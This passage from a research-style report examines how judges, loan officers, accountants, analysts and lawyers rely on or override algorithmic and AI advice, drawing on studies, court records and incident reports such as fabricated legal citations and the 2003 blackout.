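A lender can therefore tell when an officer followed bad advice to approve a loan, but not when she followed bad advice to refuse one or rejected good advice to approve one. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* says that Wang and colleagues measured correct refusals as well as correct approvals, so they evidently knew what happened to loans that evaluators would have refused. Lenders without such data, including the Chinese small-business lender in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, can compare people with AI only on the loans they approved. A lender could collect this data by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would have to bear the losses on those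 loans.

None of these trials planted errors in the advice. Doing so in live cases could harm people. For example, false advice about bail could keep someone in jail. Lenders could test officers more safely by mixing old applications with known outcomes into their normal work and changing some of the AI's recommendations. No real borrower would be affected, and officers who couldn't tell the old files from the new ones would have no reason to check them more carefully. Courts could do something similar with closed cases in training, although judges would then know it was an exercise.

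None of these trials involved infrastructure monitoring. A comparable trial in control rooms would be harder because serious failures are rare. If each control room had one serious fault every two years, a year-long trial in 50 of them would include about 25 faults, or roughly 12 in each of two groups, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Researchers could learn more from decisions that operators make every day, such as which minor alarms to investigate, and study emergencies in simulators.

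## Court records of how judges use risk scores

Courts in the United States used risk scores long before today's AI, and their records cover far more decisions than any experiment could. In Virginia and Kentucky, judges often rejected recommendations to treat low-risk defendants leniently. These judges appear to have relied too little on the scores, though some may have had good reasons based on facts the scores didn't include.

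### How a risk score reaches a judge

A risk score ranks defendants by how likely they are to miss court or commit another crime. For most scores, an official uses a checklist to add up points for facts such as earlier convictions, and the total puts the defendant in a category such as low, moderate or high risk. A separate rule turns the category into a recommendation. Lawmakers could recommend release for low-risk defendants only, or for moderate-risk ones too, without changing anyone's score.

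Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In the early 2010s, a court officer interviewed each defendant after arrest and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The officer described the case, often giving the risk level but not the points behind it. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

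In Virginia, a probation officer or prosecutor fills in worksheets after a conviction. The cover page shows the judge the sentence range that state guidelines recommend. If a nonviolent offender scores below a cutoff, a ticked box also recommends "alternative punishment", which means probation or another sentence outside jail, or a short jail term instead of prison.

Judges in both states could overrule the recommendation. They knew that a moderate-risk defendant was more likely to reoffend than a low-risk one, but they had no figure for either probability.

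### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2002, Virginia introduced statewide its risk score for drug, theft and fraud offenders, aiming to keep the lowest-risk 25% out of jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied the effects using the state's felony sentencing records.

Defendants just above the cutoff differed little from those just below it except in the recommendation, but they were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The recommendation therefore influenced sentences, but judges followed it in only 44% of the cases where it called for alternative punishment.

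Stevenson and Doleac then compared sentences before and after 2002, using defendants who weren't eligible for a score to account for other changes over time. Overall incarceration and sentence lengths did not change measurably, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. The share of offenders with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, and other measures of reoffending showed no clear improvement. The change in who got longer sentences should have reduced crime if the score helped judges pick out the riskiest offenders. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

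One reason is that judges were lenient towards young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier jail or prison terms added only nine. Yet judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to give alternative punishment to defendants under 23 than to older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation.

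Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so judges probably did this deliberately. Other departures are harder to defend. Among defendants with high scores, judges were about three percentage points less likely to give Black defendants alternative punishment than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

The score also seemed to lose influence over time. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received alternative punishment fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% later. This is the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. Judges may have decided that the score wasn't useful. One judge, whom Stevenson and Doleac quote from earlier research, said of it, "I also don't go to psychics." Or the effect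 of the initial training may have worn off.

His scepticism had some basis. The score explained less than 2% of the variation in reoffending among people who stayed out of jail and prison, and a more sophisticated model that Stevenson and Doleac built did no better. Both could still roughly sort people by risk, with the riskiest tenth reoffending about 14 percentage points more often than the safest tenth.

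Court records don't always show whose judgement determined a sentence. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence before a judge approves it. Some of judges' apparent resistance to the risk score may therefore have come from prosecutors.

### Bail in Kentucky

In June 2011, a new Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level, which had been optional, and recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. Within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level.

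Some judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others released almost none. The median judge released 37% this way, and so overruled the recommendation nearly two-thirds of the time.

The Intercept (2020) reports a larger early effect, a 13-percentage-point rise in the share of people released without having to post bail. The two figures are compatible because many defendants can afford bail. If judges stop requiring money from 13 more defendants in every hundred, but nine of them would have paid, only four more people leave jail.

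### Whether recommendations inform judges or protect them

A recommendation might change a judge's mind about how risky a defendant is. It might also protect her from blame, because if she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say she followed the state's advice.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, turned these two explanations into a test. In her model, a judge requires money bail when

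m × M > j × J

Here m is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again if released without money bail, and M is the harm that would do to the judge's reputation. The variable j is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and J is the downside for the judge of detaining someone.

Suppose j is 0.5, J is 20 and M is 100. Requiring money has an expected loss for the judge of 10 (0.5 × 20), so she requires it from anyone she thinks has more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, M falls to 50 and her threshold rises to 20%. She will now release a defendant whose risk she puts at 15%, although her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

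Kentucky judges could learn defendants' risk levels before the law, and officials did not change how they calculated them afterwards. If recommendations affect judges only through the information they contain about risk, adding them should not have changed judges' decisions. If recommendations reduce the blame judges face, judges should have become more lenient only towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, because the law set no recommendation for high-risk ones.

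Albright examined about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Release without money bail started at 31% for low- and moderate-risk defendants and rose by 15 percentage points more for them than for high-risk defendants. Some of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required judges to consider them.

To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below the boundary were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points, an increase of 6.2. She estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised the chance of avoiding money bail by between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is an increase of roughly 30–40%, since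 16% of defendants just above the boundary avoided money bail.

The lower figure is less reliable than it looks, because Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. By the same calculation, if judges had used the risk levels in only half of cases, the recommendation's effect could have been as low as zero. Her other check is more convincing. She looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors and were obviously low-risk with or without a score. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

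Recommendations therefore seem to influence judges beyond the score itself, but this doesn't prove that judges wanted protection from blame. They may have felt a duty to follow the legislature. They also had to give a reason for overruling the recommendation, although a few words were enough. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, by McLaughlin and Spiess, treats a recommendation more generally as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. A judge who doesn't know how dangerous "moderate risk" people are might also reasonably infer from advice to release them that they aren't very dangerous.

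Virginia's separate score for sex offenders offers some support for the blame explanation. The state used it only to permit longer sentences for people with high scores, yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the score was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score, an idea they had heard from several judges.

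Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the judges had not become noticeably better at using the algorithm. They may have followed it more often because they feared being blamed for ignoring a warning. But judges tend to be harsher before elections, and might have detained more of these defendants without any recommendation.

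A judge who follows a recommendation to avoid blame isn't necessarily showing automation bias, because she may have studied the evidence and disagreed with the advice. In court records, her decision would look the same as that of a judge who followed the recommendation without looking at the evidence.

In an earlier version of her paper, Albright (2024) found that Black defendants gained less from the Kentucky recommendations than white defendants with the same risk scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations.

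### When rejecting a recommendation is a mistake

A judge who overrules a risk score may be ignoring a better predictor, or she may be pursuing an aim that the score leaves out. The second explanation is more plausible at sentencing, where judges consider how much punishment someone deserves as well as the risk of another crime. A judge may think a 20-year-old doesn't deserve prison even if he is as likely to reoffend as his score implies.

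Even if risk were all that mattered, a court's records would not reveal which departures were mistakes. Suppose a judge receives 100 recommendations to release. She follows 60 of them and detains the other 40 defendants. Nine of the 60 she releases miss court or are arrested again. As with refused loan applicants, nobody knows what the other 40 would have done, and her record looks very different depending on the answer:

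| | If 4 of the 40 would have missed court or been arrested | If 20 of the 40 would have |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance (right recommendations rejected) | 36 of 87 (41%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |
| Over-reliance (wrong recommendations accepted) | 9 of 13 (69%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |

Someone who rejected 40% of the recommendations at random would have rates of 40% and 60%. The judge does slightly worse than that in the first case and much better in the second, but the court's files are the same in both.

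### Comparing judges who release different numbers of people

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates what detained defendants would have done if released. It studies bail in a large mid-Atlantic city where cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would detain, and the behavior of those people after release helps provide the estimate.

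The law in that city tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they have less room to pursue other aims than they do in sentencing. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a judge didn't score worse just for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm.

Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The results were similar within age, race and education groups of defendants, so a general preference such as leniency toward the young can't easily explain them.

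The remaining 10% of judges improved on the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, none of which the algorithm considered, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. These other judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after another defendant whose case they had handled was arrested for a serious violent crime.

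This is the best evidence that many judges under-rely on a risk score. It depends on extrapolating from lenient judges to people whom hardly any judge releases, and on judges pursuing the aim the law gives them. *Man and machine* cites a more cautious estimate by Rambachan, which allows for more varied aims, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Since 20% is a minimum, it doesn't contradict the finding that 90% of judges in one city did worse than an algorithm.

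### Randomised trials of a pretrial score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a checklist of nine risk factors that more than 40 US counties use. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release someone on a signed promise to return to court.

*Man and machine* describes results from what appears to be the same trial. The assessment's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working without it, and following them would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A judge in that setting who rejected the recommendations might well have been right.

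This finding does not necessarily contradict the poor overrides in the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they measured how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin comparison also depended on the assessment's threshold for recommending cash bail. A score can rank people well and still produce bad recommendations if that threshold is too strict. In that case, judges might do best to trust the ranking but reject many of the recommendations.

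*Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial of the same assessment in Utah to compare judges alone, judges with the assessment and the assessment alone. The researchers had all the information that judges saw for each decision, so they could compare released and detained defendants who looked alike to the judge. This comparison gives them another way to estimate what the detained defendants would have done if released.

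## Company records from lenders, accounting firms and brokerages

Lenders, accounting firms and brokerages keep records of thousands of decisions people made with AI. These records can show when people's changes to AI advice were associated with better or worse results, and whether the pattern shifted after a company changed its pay rules or software. They rarely show what would have happened if people had followed the advice. Companies and employees usually chose who used the AI and for which work, so the groups researchers compare may have differed from the start.

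### Loan officers who offered more credit

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Xia Chen, Qiang Cheng, Guanqun Dou and Shuai Shao studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 an AI model made all its lending decisions, but in mid-2023 the company brought loan officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much it could charge risky borrowers, and it wanted to reach businesses that are harder to judge from data alone.

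The AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. The table covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
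| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans these officers approved, or about 11,300 applications, so they did not simply defer to it. The share of its refusal recommendations that they overrode is unknown, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on applicants it rejects. The AI may have recommended refusing 12,000 applications in total, or 50,000.

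The officers' decisions earned about 9% more profit on average than the AI's terms would have, although their changes made about 43% of loans less profitable. The gain came mainly from lending more. Officers earned about 8.1 yuan for every 100 yuan of credit they offered, while the AI's terms would have earned 9.5. Larger loans make sense only if the lender has money to spare and the extra debt doesn't cause too many borrowers to default.

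### Estimating what the AI would have earned

The company did not lend on the AI's terms, so the researchers had to estimate the profit from doing so. They scaled each borrower's actual borrowing and repayments to the AI's recommended credit limit and applied the AI's interest rate. If the AI had recommended refusal, they assumed the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and that this person would have repaid as the real borrower did.

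In slides discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu of Boston College objects most strongly to the assumption that borrowers would have been as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the terms they actually received. Lenders use such models largely to limit defaults, yet the assumption implies that the AI's choice of terms doesn't affect defaults. The invented example below shows how the assumption could distort the results for a borrower who can repay 100,000 yuan but not 200,000.

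| | Officer doubles the AI's 100,000 yuan | Officer halves the AI's 200,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | Loss of 20,000 | Profit of 9,000 |
| Estimated result on the AI's terms | Loss of 10,000 | Profit of 18,000 |
| True result on the AI's terms | Profit of 9,000 | Loss of 20,000 |
| Officer's estimated contribution | −10,000 | −9,000 |
| Officer's true contribution | −29,000 | +29,000 |

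The method understates the harm from the generous officer and counts the cautious one's good decision as a mistake.

The researchers found similar patterns when they left out the 16% of loans in default, meaning those with a payment more than ten days late. The assumption is safer for the remaining borrowers, because someone who paid on time on an officer's generous terms would probably have repaid a smaller loan too. But leaving out defaults removes the loans on which officers may have done the most harm. The company eventually recovers the principal on nearly all its loans, if necessary by contacting borrowers' relatives, so the losses may usually be smaller than in the example. Liu suggests predicting late payment separately for the AI's terms, or using the AI's own risk score.

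### When officers added value

Officers had to explain their decisions in writing, and the researchers used these comments to identify facts that the AI lacked. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Officers' estimated contribution was higher by 0.46% of the amount lent, or 460 yuan on 100,000, when they mentioned such family support, and by 0.44% when they explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow. This fits the randomised trial in which suppliers improved on a credit model mainly when they dealt with obscure private companies. However, Liu points out that officers may approve applicants because they have heard something favourable, so part of the association could reflect whom they approved.

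Officers contributed less when they came from the same province as the borrower (by 1.00% of the amount lent) or had fallen behind their colleagues in approvals that day (by 0.70%). The company encourages competition by showing everyone's progress on a large screen in real time. It assigned applications at random, so officers could not seek out borrowers from their own province, which makes favouritism a more credible explanation for the same-province result.

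The researchers also looked for algorithm aversion. They expected the AI to have an advantage when a borrower had loans elsewhere, because these cases are complicated, but officers contributed 1.47% less in them. They also treated an officer's request for documents the AI had already processed as a probable sign of distrust, and officers contributed 0.48% less in those cases. Unlike the experiments with auditors, neither result demonstrates aversion in the strict sense, because officers never received the same advice from a person. Officers may also have requested documents simply to check the AI.

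The way profit was estimated may also explain part of the result for borrowers with other loans. An officer who lends less to an indebted borrower to prevent a default appears to have given up profit, like the cautious officer in the example. In one check, the researchers assumed that people would have borrowed the same amount on the AI's terms if its limit allowed, so lending less no longer counted against officers. The estimated effect of other loans then shrank by more than half.

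Officers also contributed 0.23% less during the busiest hours and 0.39% less around public holidays, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. A tired officer might accept the AI's terms without thinking or change them carelessly, and profit alone doesn't show which mistake the officer made. Together, the measures explain only about 3% of the variation between loans, so they hardly help predict which decisions will turn out badly.

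### Judging officers on defaults

Before July 2024, the company had no formal policy for evaluating officers and did not explicitly consider loan quality. On 1 July, it began to weigh equally the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. The table shows how several conditions were associated with officers' estimated contribution, as a percentage of the amount lent, before and after the change.

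| Condition | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Comments mention business prospects | No clear effect | +0.47 |
| Comments mention family support | No clear effect | +0.79 |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.57 | No clear effect |
| Local staff in a remote area, where officers can rarely visit them | −0.88 | No clear effect |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
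| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has processed | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours of the day | No clear effect | −0.60 |

Officers seem to have made better use of what they learned about borrowers once defaults affected their evaluations. Favouritism and weak supervision of local staff did less harm, but falling behind colleagues did more, as did the supposed signs of aversion and fatigue. The researchers suggest that officers relied less on the AI once loan quality counted in their evaluations, and that decisions became more tiring.

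The apparent rise in aversion could instead mean that the policy worked. Officers penalised for defaults have good reason to lend less to people already in debt, and the profit estimate counts that caution as a loss.

The policy's effect is also difficult to separate from that of other changes, because the policy applied to every officer at once. At about the same time, the company separated the department that approves loans from the one that finds borrowers. One executive had run both, so the split may have reduced the pressure to approve doubtful applications. The researchers also had to exclude 6,791 loans that were not yet fully due, probably mostly from later in the year. The evidence would have been much stronger if the company had introduced the policy for half its officers first.

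### Reviewers who raised interest rates

Human reviewers at LendingClub, a US lending platform, tended to raise the interest rates set by its algorithm. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), a poster for the machine-learning conference ICML, analysed the company's loan records from 2007 to 2020. After the algorithm set a rate, staff verified some applications, including some that LendingClub chose at random. Borrowers whose applications staff had verified paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond the algorithm's own predictions.

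Higher interest rates can cause defaults by making loans harder to repay. To separate this effect from reviewers' good judgement, Woo and colleagues used rate changes from a 2016 funding shock at LendingClub, which were unrelated to individual borrowers' risk. They concluded that reviewers had mainly recognised risks the algorithm missed.

Woo and colleagues think the reviewers saw the same information as the algorithm but interpreted it differently. Reviewers can also get information the algorithm lacks by verifying an application, for example by discovering that an applicant exaggerated his income. An article from Harvard explains that LendingClub's algorithms could not tell whether applicants were truthful, so staff sometimes contacted the applicants' employers.

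The comparison may not be fully random either. LendingClub also verified applications it thought needed review, and those borrowers may have been riskier in ways their recorded profiles did not show. The Harvard article cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification dropped out because they did not respond to requests. Those who remained may have differed from borrowers who never faced verification.

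Reviewers can also correctly identify riskier borrowers and still overcharge them. If they add two percentage points to the rates of people whose extra risk justifies only one, their adjustments will still predict default. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may have been too cautious, perhaps because their interests differed from the company's or they were unsure about the AI. The Chinese officers, by contrast, were under pressure to approve loans, at least before July 2024.

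### Accountants and confidence scores

Some accounting software shows how confident the AI is in each answer, which can help people decide what to check. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed transaction records from 79 small and midsize firms that used such software. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants tended to step in when the AI's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the software had flagged it as uncertain.

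The seniors' approach can save a lot of time. Suppose the AI classifies 1,000 transactions, of which 900 have a confidence score of 99% and 100 have a score of 70%. If the scores are accurate, it will make about nine mistakes in the first group and 30 in the second. An accountant who checks only the second group reviews a tenth of the transactions and can find about 30 of the 39 mistakes. The other nine will go unnoticed, and there could be many more if the 99% scores are too high.

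Accepting uncertain output isn't necessarily over-reliance. If the AI is 70% likely to be right about a transaction and a junior accountant only 60%, she should accept its answer unless she can ask someone more experienced. Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, warn that less experienced accountants may "under-utilize the AI's suggestions".

The difference between senior and junior accountants may be fairly small. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI when it suggested different categories for uncertain transactions, and suggests that this could let AI errors into the accounts.

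Accountants who used AI finished monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept ledgers that were 12% more detailed, but neither result shows that the accounts were more accurate. Software that splits payroll into bonuses, benefits and meals can still put a payment under the wrong heading, and accountants might finish sooner because they check less.

The firms had also chosen to use AI, as Choi and Xie acknowledge, and better-run firms may have been more likely to do so. The survey has a similar limitation, since almost all the respondents were customers of the software company that worked with the researchers, according to a blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). To address self-selection, Choi and Xie registered a plan for an experiment in which about 300 accountants would do similar tasks, some with AI and some without.

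### A revised estimate for financial analysts

Xue, Zhang and Zhu have substantially revised their study of analysts who used FactSet after it added generative AI in December 2023. The two versions of *Generative AI for Analysts* report these changes:

| | December 2025 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct information sources | +40% | +26% |
| Topics covered | +34% | +24% |
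| Analytical methods | +25% | +21% |
| Forecasts | Errors up 59% | Relative accuracy down 0.157 standard deviations |

The new accuracy measure is the difference between an analyst's error and the median error of analysts who had forecast the same company's earnings in the previous 90 days, divided by the standard deviation of those analysts' errors. If the standard deviation is ten cents a share, a fall of 0.157 in the measure means the analyst's error grew by about 1.6 cents relative to the median. This can't be converted into a percentage rise in errors without knowing how large they were to begin with, so the two versions' results are not directly comparable.

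New forecasts usually benefit from recent information, and the average one in the sample was 0.435 standard deviations more accurate than the recent median. The estimated decline in accuracy would remove about a third of that advantage, so AI-assisted forecasts could still be more accurate than the recent median.

The new version emphasises that the decline was concentrated among analysts with heavier demands on their attention:

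| Sign of heavy demands | Change in accuracy under heavy demands | Change under lighter demands |
|---|---|---|
| Following more companies than the median analyst | −0.174 | +0.044 |
| Working in a smaller team | −0.191 | −0.020 |
| Revising forecasts for several companies in one day | −0.205 | −0.066 |

All three declines under heavy demands were statistically significant, and none of the changes under lighter demands were. But the evidence that the two groups differed from each other is weaker. The researchers tested only for differences in the direction they expected, and none of the three differences would be significant at the usual 5% threshold in a test that allowed for either direction.

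### Overload or automation bias

FactSet's AI platform, Mercury, mainly helps analysts find data and make charts. It does not typically give them an earnings forecast to accept or reject. Conflicting signals became more common in reports after its launch and were associated with less accurate forecasts. An analyst who wrongly weighs ten good signs against eight bad ones is making a mistake but not showing automation bias.

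Xue and colleagues also tested whether analysts had rushed out AI material without reviewing it. They reasoned that, if so, accuracy would have fallen most in reports published within three days of an earnings announcement, but it did not. This is weak evidence against complacency, because an analyst can publish a report weeks later without having checked its figures.

The results for busy analysts don't settle the question either, because analysts who follow many companies are more likely both to be overloaded with information and to accept a wrong figure. Records of Mercury's answers would help distinguish the two. Overload should lead to errors in both directions, whereas automation bias should pull forecasts towards the AI's mistakes. For instance, if Mercury understated a company's debt, analysts who accepted the figure would tend to underestimate its interest costs.

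Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet as a source, but not which analysts used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50% after Mercury's launch. Some analysts who cited FactSet may have used only its ordinary data, and some who did not cite it may have used ChatGPT. Reports that cited competing data providers did not change in the same way, so a general improvement in data platforms probably doesn't explain the results. The researchers also compared reports by the same analysts, which rules out fixed differences in skill as an explanation. But analysts may have turned to FactSet more often when a company had become hard to forecast.

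### Brokerages that invest in AI

In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang found that analysts forecast earnings more accurately at brokerages that had integrated more AI into their work. They attribute much of the improvement to less fatigue and less excessive optimism. Brokerages that invest heavily in AI can probably also afford better analysts and data, which could explain some of the difference.

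Both studies could be right, because Xue and colleagues compared reports from the same brokerage in the same year. Suppose AI cuts a brokerage's average forecast error from 10 cents a share to 8, but its reports that cite FactSet have an average error of 8.5 cents and its other reports 7.5. Kimbrough and colleagues would find that AI was associated with better forecasts, while Xue and colleagues would find that FactSet's AI was associated with worse ones.

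The brokerages may also have used AI for different purposes, which could explain why Kimbrough and colleagues found that AI reduced the effects of fatigue, whereas Xue and colleagues found the clearest losses on busy days. A tool that takes over routine work should help a tired analyst, but one that gives her more to read may add to her workload.

At brokerages that invested in AI, analysts with less experience of the company they were forecasting benefited more, whereas among accountants the more experienced benefited most. AI may help analysts who are new to a company by supplying background that their colleagues already know. An accountant deciding whether to accept an uncertain classification needs to know enough to recognise a wrong one.

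## Incident reports and surveys of practitioners

After a serious failure, investigators can often reconstruct what people knew at each moment and what they could have checked. Company records rarely contain that much detail. But investigators examine only the failures that someone noticed, and they already know the outcome. Incident reports are therefore better evidence of how automation bias happens than of how often it happens.

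### Invented citations in court filings

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, records their explanation that their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

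Looking up all six cases at five minutes each would have taken half an hour, plus perhaps a trip to a law library. The original filing looks like automation bias because the lawyers skipped this easy check, but their later conduct doesn't, because the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and consciously avoided the truth.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, a little over a third. Lawyers' share is higher in the United States. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-data company, downloaded the database in October and found lawyers in 587 of 1,492 US entries (39%). Some entries record only a warning, and 116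 of the 587 mention a professional sanction.

US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October. That is a poor record so long after *Mata*, but many more lawyers now use AI. The US has about 1.3 million lawyers, so 361 cases is roughly one for every 3,600 lawyers. The earlier prediction that informed lawyers would file few invented citations may still be right, although nobody knows how many have gone unnoticed.

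The number of cases from all filers has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI tools. If he is right, it doesn't show that people check more carefully. The fall may also shrink as he finds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases in the database dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older.

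Senior lawyers can also be misled by false citations from AI. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search. People who get AI answers from a search may not think of themselves as using an AI tool, so a warning about chatbots might not help. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's running list, had reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by October.

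### Why these errors come to light

Lawyers have good reason to check an opponent's citations, because exposing a fake damages the other side's credibility. Judges check citations too. These checks cost money, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's complaint that fake citations waste the time of the court and the opposing party. A lawyer who doesn't check their own citations therefore bears only part of the loss.

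Other mistakes are harder to find. Hicks points out that only a careful reader will discover that a real case doesn't support the argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client will recognise a needless concession. An opponent who benefits from that concession has no reason to mention it. A misread contract may get even less scrutiny unless the parties dispute it. Invented citations therefore probably make up a much larger share of the AI errors that courts report than of the errors lawyers make.

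### Federal court orders withdrawn in 2025

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers in the cases found serious mistakes. The judges, Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025), wrote to the courts' administrative office that members of their staff had used AI. The table combines their accounts with the errors listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

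| | New Jersey securities case | Mississippi schools case |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law-school intern, for research with ChatGPT | A law clerk, for drafting with Perplexity |
| Errors | False quotations and wrong outcomes of earlier cases | Parties and individuals who weren't in the case, and misquoted state law |
| Date of order | 30 June | 20 July |
| Who found the errors | Defence lawyers, who wrote to the judge on 22 July | The state's lawyers, within three days |

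Comparing the names in the Mississippi order with the case file would have taken minutes. Checking the New Jersey quotations would have taken longer, but the defence lawyers evidently did so. Both judges wrote that drafts normally went through several reviews, including a citation check, and that staff had mistakenly issued these drafts before they were reviewed.

The intern and the clerk may have shown automation bias, but neither judge described how they had checked the AI's work. The failure at the review stage was different, because no review took place. An experiment on over-reliance would miss this failure, since every participant sees the advice and decides whether to follow it.

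Neals had already prohibited his staff from using AI for legal research, but only verbally, and he has since put the rule in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. Wingate's approach seems more likely to catch mistakes because it doesn't depend on people admitting that they used AI. But a printed copy proves only that the case exists, and a tired reviewer could attach it without comparing it with the draft.

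In remarks posted on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, Senator Chuck Grassley, who had demanded the explanations, argued that judges should be as accountable as lawyers, who can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. The judges' reputations suffered, but the parties would have borne most of the loss if nobody had noticed the errors.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, where alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had failed without the operators knowing. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces what happened minute by minute.

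FirstEnergy's alarms stopped shortly after 14:14. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and no alarm sounded. The control system was still collecting accurate data, so the operators could have found the failures by searching through its many screens. But doing this continuously would have been slow and tiring, and they did not know they needed to.

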